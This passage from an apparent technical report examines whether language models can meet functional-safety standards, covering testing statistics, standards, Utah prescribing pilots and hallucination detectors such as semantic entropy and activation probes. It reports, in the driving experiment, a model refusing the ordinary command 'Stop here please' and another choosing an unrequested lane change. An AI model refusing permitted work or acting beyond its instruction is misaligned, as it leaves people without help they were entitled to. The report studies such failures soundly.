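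Engineers can't test every input instead, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. They can divide the prompts into groups and test some from each, but a model can answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another in the same group.

### Response time

A safety function with a deadline needs a guaranteed maximum response time, and a low average is not enough. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, researchers spoke 30 commands to a system that transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model, and turns the result into a driving command. These are the times for the whole process:

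| Model | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | not given | 105.1 s |

A car travelling at 100 km/h covers almost 3 kilometres in 105 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but the longest time in 30 trials is not a guaranteed maximum for any model. Speech recognition alone took more than a second on average.

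Developers can limit how much reasoning a model writes out, so the researchers go too far in concluding that models which do this are entirely unsuitable for cars. Processing time depends mainly on the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and developers can cap both. If a model on its own processor needs at most 30 milliseconds per token, including its share of the time to read the prompt, an answer of at most 20 tokens takes no more than 0.6 seconds. The developers would have to prove the 30-millisecond limit and decide what the machine does if the answer is incomplete. Bounded response time is probably the easiest of these requirements for a language model to meet, provided it doesn't run on a shared server.

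### Known failure modes

Engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the effects of each failure. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. Engineers can make a similar list for a language model's output, which can be wrong, missing, late or in the wrong format. If the model can only choose from 12 valve states, they can examine the effect of every wrong choice.

Developers can't list everything that will trigger those failures. In the driving experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help when given the command "Stop here please". In another run, the speech recogniser produced no text from the command to slow down and move to the right lane, and Claude Opus 4.5 then chose to change to the left lane. A developer might have predicted an empty transcript, but would have expected the model to do nothing or ask again.

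Simpler networks have had similar problems. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes a 2018 accident in Arizona in which an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing how it classified her in the five seconds before the collision.

### When the supplier changes the model

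Changes made after a system entered service were the primary cause of 20% of the control-system failures in the British study that IEC cites. IEC 61508-3 therefore lists impact analysis, re-verification of every changed or affected module, and regression tests among its techniques for modifying software.

Retesting only the modules affected by a change works well if engineers can tell which ones those are. In a neural network, any change to the parameters can affect every answer. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can weaken the measures against another. Testing only arithmetic is therefore not enough, even if the supplier's release note lists the change as "improved arithmetic".

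A company that uses a supplier's hosted model has even less control. It usually can't see the training data or influence the training, and it may not be able to keep using the old version when the supplier updates the model. If the company runs its own frozen copy, it can keep the same version, but it will still know little about how the supplier trained the model. It will also have to go without the supplier's later corrections or repeat its assessment for each one.

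Under US medical-device rules, a manufacturer can change an AI device without a new application if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved a plan describing the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. This is only a partial solution, because such a plan suits the manufacturer's own planned retraining much better than an unexplained update from a supplier.

### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

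IEC 61508-3 has an entry for artificial intelligence in its table of software architecture techniques. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard gives no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at every higher level. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but must justify the choice and agree it with the assessor.

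The entry's full name is "artificial intelligence – fault correction". IEC 61508-7 describes it as AI that predicts and corrects faults in a control system, using rules that could come directly from the specification. That sounds more like the rule-based AI of earlier decades than a neural network. Braband and Schäbe argue that the entry covers systems that change their own behaviour after a fault, and that it doesn't apply to AI that performs the main function.

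Their reading fits the wording but gives a developer little practical help, because a model outside the scope of this entry would still have to meet all the other requirements in IEC 61508-3. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reported that nobody he knew who was working on the standard's third edition could see how a deep neural network might meet them. According to TR 5469, the AI entry is under review for future editions.

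The European railway software standard also has a table with an entry for AI and machine learning. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment would explain that the table is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. The amendment would also give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. These changes would make it easier to use a language model in the design office, but not in the signalling.

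### Where standards require determinism

Safety standards usually require something narrower than identical output for identical input, although engineers often say that they require deterministic software. Rabanser and colleagues report that the FAA requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software, but the document they cite comes from SAE International, an industry standards body. Their nuclear example, mandatory response times for reactor computers, concerns timing rather than identical output.

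IEC 61508-3 also mainly addresses timing and resources. Its techniques include running tasks in a fixed cycle, guaranteeing a maximum response time, and allocating memory in advance. According to Braband and Schäbe, the standard requires a predictable system, meaning one whose systematic failures are negligible and whose random failures are rare enough. They argue that an AI system can meet this requirement if its behaviour is statistically predictable, even when its individual outputs vary.

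DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, explicitly required that a development tool always give the same output for the same input in the same environment before developers could qualify it and so rely on its output without checking it. A language model running on batch-invariant software could meet that condition, but it would also have to meet the other conditions for qualification.

Determinism still makes compliance much easier. If a test passes today and fails tomorrow with nothing changed, an assessor can't tell which result to accept. But making a model deterministic meets few of the requirements above.

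### The newer documents

Standards bodies and regulators have been writing rules for machine learning for several years. Most of these rules assume that a developer trains a network for one task, tests it and then freezes it.

| Document | Status | Relevance to general-purpose language models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, guidance only | Covers all AI in principle, but its main worked example is a camera network |
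| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026 | Covers all AI, with details on machine learning |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Discusses alignment with human intent briefly |
| ARP6983/ED-324, aviation | Joint project of SAE and EUROCAE | Designed for models that no longer learn in service |
| EASA concept paper | Second issue published in 2024 | Covers machine learning that assists or works with people |
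| FAA roadmap for AI safety | Published in 2024 | Separates AI that is fixed after training from AI that keeps learning |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final version published in 2024 | Can apply if the model is part of a medical device |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted in 2024, applies in stages | Applies to high-risk systems, including those built on such models |

TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I systems using existing safety standards. Class II systems need additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. The report assigns a pedestrian-detection network to Class II after identifying questions its developers must answer, such as whether the road resembles the training data and whether small changes to the image alter the result.

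TR 5469 doesn't assign language models to a class. A frozen model that sorts reports into 12 categories might qualify for Class II. A model that answers any question in free text looks more like Class III, because nobody has a complete set of methods for showing that its answers are safe.

In a 2024 paper, Ladkin notes that TR 5469 contains no mandatory requirements, although courts may treat it as evidence of good practice. In a 2025 message, he describes its successor, TS 22440, as much more detailed and says it will explain how to use "encapsulated" deep networks in critical systems. The scope of TS 22440, as published by the British standards body BSI, includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI used in development. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026.

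For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 supplements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, which describes most hallucinations fairly well. ISO/PAS 8800 adds methods for AI, including adversarial testing, robustness testing and reward modelling. A carmaker can run the tests on a purchased model, but reward modelling usually requires control over the model's training.

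Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require determinism. It applies to the finished system, so a company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's language model can't leave compliance to the supplier. A separate part of the Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give such companies information about what their models can and can't do.

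Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements were to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but future rules under those laws must take its requirements into account.

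### Is the conflict one of principle?

Some specialists think that language models and safety standards are incompatible. Ladkin (2024) argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. The paper excludes language models, but they fit this description at least as well as the smaller networks it considers. Ludvigsen reaches a similar conclusion about cybersecurity law in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025), arguing that language models have trouble meeting even basic traceability duties and that in some situations the right solution is not to use them.

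Ladkin's 2025 message extends the objection to code that a language model writes. IEC 61508-3 has more than 50 documentation requirements for code, and he expects that no human assessor would believe a model's claim to have met them all. That is a good reason not to accept the claim, but it doesn't rule out using the code. Engineers can specify, trace and test a short control program whether a person or a model wrote it, and a person can take responsibility for the documents. The conflict with the standard is much greater when the model itself makes decisions during operation.

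Braband and Schäbe think that standards can accommodate even that case, if developers can calculate the probability of error. They use a simple classifier that labels an object "left" if a measurement is at most z and "right" if it is higher. If measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the share of left objects it gets wrong is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

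where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With m = 0, σ = 1 and z = 3, the error is 0.135%, which is within the SIL 2 range for failure on demand. But if σ is really 1.5, the error is 2.3%, about 17 times as high and only good enough for SIL 1.

Braband and Schäbe require developers to disclose the model to the assessor, show that it is the right kind of model, and show that the training data represent the conditions of use. A company that buys access to a commercial language model can't do most of this. Even with full access, nobody has a formula like the one above for questions that operators ask in their own words.

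Others propose varying the requirements with the risk. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues call for graded certification of AI agents, similar to the levels in aviation and car safety. Otten and colleagues grade uses of language models by how independently the model acts and how much damage a mistake could do. Using a model to help with documentation can fall in the lowest grade, while letting it directly change control logic falls in the highest.

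Grading helps a company decide where to be strict, and most uses in a design office could pass under it, but it doesn't make the strict requirements any easier to meet. At the highest grade, Otten and colleagues call for comprehensive validation, explanations that ensure predictable behaviour, and a fallback, which is the one of the three that engineers already know how to build.

Language models therefore conflict with the standards in principle only if the model itself has to meet every requirement. IEC 61508 assigns the integrity level to the whole safety function, and TR 5469 allows conventional parts to supervise the AI or take over from it. A developer can then assign the strictest requirements to a part that engineers can specify, trace and test.

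## How much testing can prove

A developer who gives a language model part of a safety function has to show that the model fails rarely enough. Engineers cannot yet do this by analysing a large model's parameters, so the evidence must come mainly from tests. If the test questions resemble real use and someone can grade the answers reliably, tests can show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 or even 10,000 demands, but not that it meets the failure rates regulators expect of critical aircraft systems. Adding a second model helps less than one might expect, because both models tend to fail on the same inputs.

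### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of demands, and the demands are independent, the chance that it handles n of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

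This is called the rule of three. The bounds in the table are also the highest failure rates that the four safety integrity levels allow for functions that act on demand.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Highest rate allowed at |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | SIL 1 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | SIL 2 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | SIL 4 |

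In the earlier pressure valve example, the sensor and valve use up part of the allowed failure rate, so the model must meet a stricter limit than the system as a whole. The model could fail on at most one demand in 370, and showing that it meets this limit would take about 1,100 trials without a failure.

A model that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a model that fails a tenth as often has only a 74% chance. A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000.

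For functions that run continuously, the rule applies to hours of operation instead of demands. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the target for catastrophic failures in large aircraft, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

### Why more testing doesn't reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

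Running many copies of a program costs less now, and a million of them could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But each copy would need its own realistic and independent sequence of flights, including faults and weather that nobody has recorded. The result would depend on how well the simulator represented the world.

Testers could instead find and repair faults, then extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

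The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later repairs improve reliability less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only further testing would reveal.

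Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because such systems are not usually real-time, and because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. But many uses of language models fit this case. An assistant that classifies a few alarms a month could process 30,000 test cases in about a day, and most of the work would go into writing realistic cases and grading the answers.

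*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, however good the software.

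### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know that the same team built reliable systems before, or that a similar product has worked for years. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines such prior beliefs with test results, to ask how much this knowledge helps. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another t hours without one is

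R(t) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the engineer's belief before the test. For an engineer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini set a = 1 and b = 0, so

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without a failure.

An engineer might already believe that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours (a = 1 and b = 1,000,000). After a 1,000-hour test without a failure, that figure rises to 1,001,000 hours. Nearly all of the engineer's confidence comes from the initial belief, so that belief needs its own evidence.

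A good record of past projects provides less evidence than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the engineer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes, this probability is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also lack one for comparing a new language model with its predecessor, which may differ in training data, size and post-training.

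Mathematical proof can add a different kind of evidence, but it covers only properties that engineers can specify, such as the repeatable outputs in the Vosti proof. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence would raise confidence somewhat but not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need ultra-reliable software.

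### Why language models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in real use. If a test leaves out a kind of message that makes up 1% of real use, the model could fail on every such message and have a real failure rate of 1%, even after 30,000 perfect trials. If the test includes these messages in the right proportion, it contains about 300 of them, so the upper bound on the failure rate for that kind of message is still 1%. A developer worried about messages sent during an emergency should therefore test them separately and in large numbers.

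The rule still holds when the range of possible inputs is unlimited. Testers don't need to try every prompt, just as pollsters don't need to interview everyone, provided they can take a fair sample. But nobody has a list of future messages to sample from. Records from the old system help, but operators may write differently once they have an assistant that understands ordinary sentences, and differently again after they have learned to trust it.

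Engineers also can't test a language model only on extreme cases and assume it will handle the rest. If a beam holds 10 tonnes, it will normally hold 5. Littlewood and Strigini note that software lacks this kind of continuity, since specific combinations of events cause its failures. A language model that handles a long and confusing message may still fail on a short one.

Large test sets can contain fewer independent trials than they appear to. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model always passes or fails all versions of a scenario together, the 30,000 prompts provide only as much evidence as 300, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Models often fail one version of a task and solve the others, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, so rewordings add some information. Repeating the same prompt on a deterministic system adds no information.

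Testing also requires a way to tell whether an output is correct. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, explains that conventional testing relies on a well-defined way to do this, called a test oracle. A program can check whether a model chose the correct valve state from 12 options. But a person or another model has to grade free text, and both make mistakes.

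If the grader misses a share m of failures at random, the bound after n trials with no reported failure becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − m))

A grader that misses one failure in five raises the number of trials needed for a bound of 10⁻⁴ from 30,000 to 37,500, which is manageable. Mistakes that the model and grader share are much worse, because no number of trials will reveal them. If both have learned the same outdated torque value, the grader will accept it every time. False alarms also take time, since a person has to examine each one, and a grader that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers will produce about 300 in 30,000 trials.

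All this evidence becomes weaker when the supplier updates the model or, as Zhou adds, the developer changes the prompt template or the documents the model consults. A person who grades one answer a minute needs 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to grade 30,000 answers. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the results will be out of date almost as soon as they are complete.

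Developers can save some of this work by running the old test prompts through the new model and grading only the answers that have changed. This is valid only if nobody has used those prompts to train or adjust the new model. Otherwise, its success on those prompts is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Two trials in Utah show how much evidence real deployments provide. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) relaxes some state rules for 12 months and binds the company to a safety protocol, but does not endorse the technology.

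ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's description of the three stages. The last column of the table applies the rule of three, assuming that each patient receives one prescription and the reviewers find no errors.

| Stage | Review by physicians | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
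| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or escalated case | Depends on the number reviewed |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The agreement target allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases. If there are five, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements may be harmless, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

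Requiring no serious adverse events among 500 patients would not reliably detect a rare harm. If a treatment plan seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500. The third stage could provide much more evidence if the service grows. With 10,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would review 1,000, and three months without an error would lower the bound on the error rate to 0.1%, provided the AI and its patients stayed much the same.

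These numbers may be good enough for acne, which the company chose because its treatment is well understood and low-risk, but they would not be for a drug whose fatal dose is close to its helpful one. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, physicians would have to review about 30,000 prescriptions without finding an error.

The other pilot began in January 2026 and uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2% per class. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state about their concerns. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which describes such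 agreements as controlled tests of safety, but a test of this size can reveal only common errors.

Early results from the renewal pilot also show that physicians are imperfect graders. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that they agreed with 91% of the AI's decisions to renew, rising to 97% after a second physician's review. The second review therefore cleared two thirds of the apparent errors. If a single review can be wrong this often, it cannot by itself establish an error rate of 0.1%.

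### Adding a second model

Engineers often use two components so that one can catch the other's failures. If two models each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. If a tenth of each model's failures are shared, they fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

Failures can coincide even if the two models have no direct connection. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each model fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest, then each model fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and since 1% of inputs are hard, they fail together on one input in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason separately written programs fail together. Another is that different programmers make similar mistakes.

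In an experiment published in 1986 and described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. If they had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. The actual number was much higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude from later research that using several versions does improve reliability, but that experts disagree about how much.

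Assuming that programs fail independently can greatly change a calculated failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each with a one in a million chance of failing on any vote. The system fails if two or more are wrong on the same vote. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about 1 in 100.

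A test long enough to reveal the difference is usually impractical. In another of their examples, the system has one coincident failure every 10 million hours. If failures were independent, the rate would be at least hundreds of times lower. Yet testers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely see no coincident failures.

Language models from different companies have more in common than separately written programs because developers train them on much of the same web text. In *Humanity's First Exam*, one prompt in a family of four spatial prompts caused most of the family's errors, which shows how strongly models' failures can coincide. If a tester picked one of the four at random and gave it to two models with the average error rate for that prompt, both would be wrong about 13% of the time, compared with about 4% if their errors were independent. This is an extreme case,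 so the figure doesn't apply to everyday questions.

How the system uses the two answers also matters. If it stops whenever they differ, a wrong answer gets through only when both models give it. Two models that misread a gauge at random will often give different readings, and the comparison will then catch the error. But if both learned the same outdated limit, they will agree on it and the system will not stop.

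Engineers would need to run 3 million trials without a matching wrong answer to show, by testing alone, that a pair of models produces such answers less than once in a million demands. They cannot validly estimate that rate by multiplying the two models' separate failure rates. A model is better paired with a mechanical relief valve than with another model, because the valve responds to pressure and not to text, so a confusing message cannot make it fail.

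## Catching false statements before they are acted on

If a model isn't accurate enough for a task, developers can add a detector, a program that examines each answer and blocks those that look false. Some detectors measure the model's uncertainty or read its internal activity, while others compare the answer with documents or ask another model to judge it. All of them miss some false answers and block some true ones. Their error rates depend heavily on the subject, so a detector that works well on one kind of question can be nearly useless on another.

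### Two kinds of error

A detector's miss rate is the share of false answers it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of true answers it blocks. Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score and block those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

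Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with a single number, the AUROC. This is the discrimination measure used in the agent tests, and here it is the chance that a false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a true one (0.5 for random scores). *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers, which reached an AUROC of 0.90. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine items, it missed 28% of the invented ones. An engineer needs to know both of these rates, and they can't be worked out from the AUROC alone.

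### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave each token it wrote. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities pᵢ, a measure called perplexity combines them:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ ln pᵢ)

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when every token had a probability of 1. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a perplexity of about 1.41. A high perplexity shows that other words were also likely, but those words may have meant the same thing or been equally true. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct answers for Richard Feynman's birthplace.

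Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that stated confidence was generally a weaker signal than disagreement between several answers. On one small Llama model, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while three methods that compared answers scored 0.68 to 0.69.

### Semantic entropy

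Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The software samples several answers at a temperature above zero, and another model compares them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If group k contains a share pₖ of the answers, the entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it, is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose an operator asks at what pressure a relief valve opens, and the software samples ten answers. Six mean 2.6 bar, three mean 2.8 bar and one means 3.0 bar. "It opens at 2.6 bar" and "The opening pressure is 260 kPa" both belong to the first group. The entropy is

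H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would block the answer. If nine answers had meant 2.6 bar and one 2.8 bar, the entropy would be 0.33 and the answer would get through.

If the model has learned an outdated limit from many documents, it may give that limit all ten times. The entropy is then 0, as it would be for a correct answer that the model gives every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and for about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Semantic entropy can't catch these errors without also blocking every true answer that the model gives consistently.

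Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect on four models. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the false answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. A value below 0.5 means the method usually rated false answers as safer than true ones. Token probabilities also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

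This problem may matter more in larger models. When Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors therefore can't be detected by asking the same question again.

### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. To train theirs, Obeso and colleagues had several open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, labelled each item as supported or not. The probe then learned to predict these labels from the activations h at each token:

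p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. Training raises p for at least one token in each invented item and lowers it elsewhere. The model already computes h, so the probe adds almost no computation and can flag a false date while the model is still writing.

The best version also trains a small set of parameters added to the model itself. The table shows the share of false items or answers this version caught in Llama 3.3 70B's output at a 10% false alarm rate.

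| Test | Semantic entropy | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 72% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 95% |
| Medical answers, not used in training | 26% | 71% |
| Mathematics, not used in training | 40% | 65% |

These figures are approximate because the labels contain errors. In a check on texts with planted mistakes, the labelling process missed 19% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probe mainly detects invented items, so it could miss a real torque value attached to the wrong bolt.

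Obeso and colleagues used a probe to block doubtful answers to short factual questions, and the remaining answers were more accurate. But to reduce hallucinations meaningfully, the researchers had to block about half of the correct answers too, and they concluded that the method wasn't ready for high-stakes use.

A probe normally needs access to the model that wrote the answer, which rules out most commercial models. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this by having a separate open model read the source documents, the question and the finished answer, then probing that model's activations. After training on 15,090 labelled answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, depending on which model did the reading. Asking the same models whether each answer was supported gave an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.73, so their activations contained useful information that their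 replies did not.

When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran the reading model at a different precision from the one used in training, the AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. An operator who changes the number format to save memory would therefore need to retest the probe.

A second model can also help detect self-consistent errors, because different models often repeat different falsehoods. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the original model with a probe on a second model, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

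### Probes on new subjects

Some studies report better results. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.952 with a simple linear classifier, and more complicated classifiers added little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports scores from 0.90 to above 0.99 on standard datasets. Such scores are much less impressive if the classifier was trained on the same kind of question it was tested on.

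Li and colleagues' comparison shows how much performance varies even with suitable training data. The table gives AUROC scores for detectors applied to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the probe separately on part of each dataset.

| Method | Questions | Answers from documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
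| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The probe did best on all five tasks but was poor at spotting errors in summaries. Perplexity came second on all five and needs no training data, which makes it a sensible baseline for more complicated methods.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on individual neurons in five models and tested each classifier on six subjects. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others. Some of the drop may come from differences between the tasks. One task was to classify the tone of financial news, where a wrong answer isn't a hallucination in the usual sense.

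A probe can also score well without detecting falsehoods. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers based on supplied documents. Models hallucinate much more often in one of its three tasks, turning structured data into text, than in the other two. A rule that labelled every answer in that task false and every other answer true had an AUROC of 0.71, while three specialised methods scored 0.70 to 0.75. When the researchers trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on a different set of questions, the scores were close to 0.5.

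Rathmayr and colleagues also used RAGTruth, but this shortcut doesn't explain their results, because their probe scored between 0.77 and 0.88 within each task. Obeso and colleagues' probes did well on medical answers and mathematics they hadn't trained on. Training on long, varied answers seems to help, since probes trained only on short trivia did worse on long text. An engineer still can't assume that a probe will work on maintenance questions until someone has tested it on them.

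### Conformal prediction

All these methods need a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one using labelled cases and guarantees how often the result will include the correct answer.

Developers collect N questions with known answers from the conditions in which the system will work. For each one, they compute a score that is high if the model gave the correct answer little support. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

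⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean "round up". With 999 cases and α = 5%, this is the 950th score. For each new question, the system keeps every possible answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

For a model that reports one of 12 valve states, the score could be 1 minus the probability the model gives to a state. If the 950th score is 0.8, the system keeps every state with a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the model gives "stuck shut" 0.55, "closed" 0.30 and every other state less than 0.2, the system reports both "stuck shut" and "closed".

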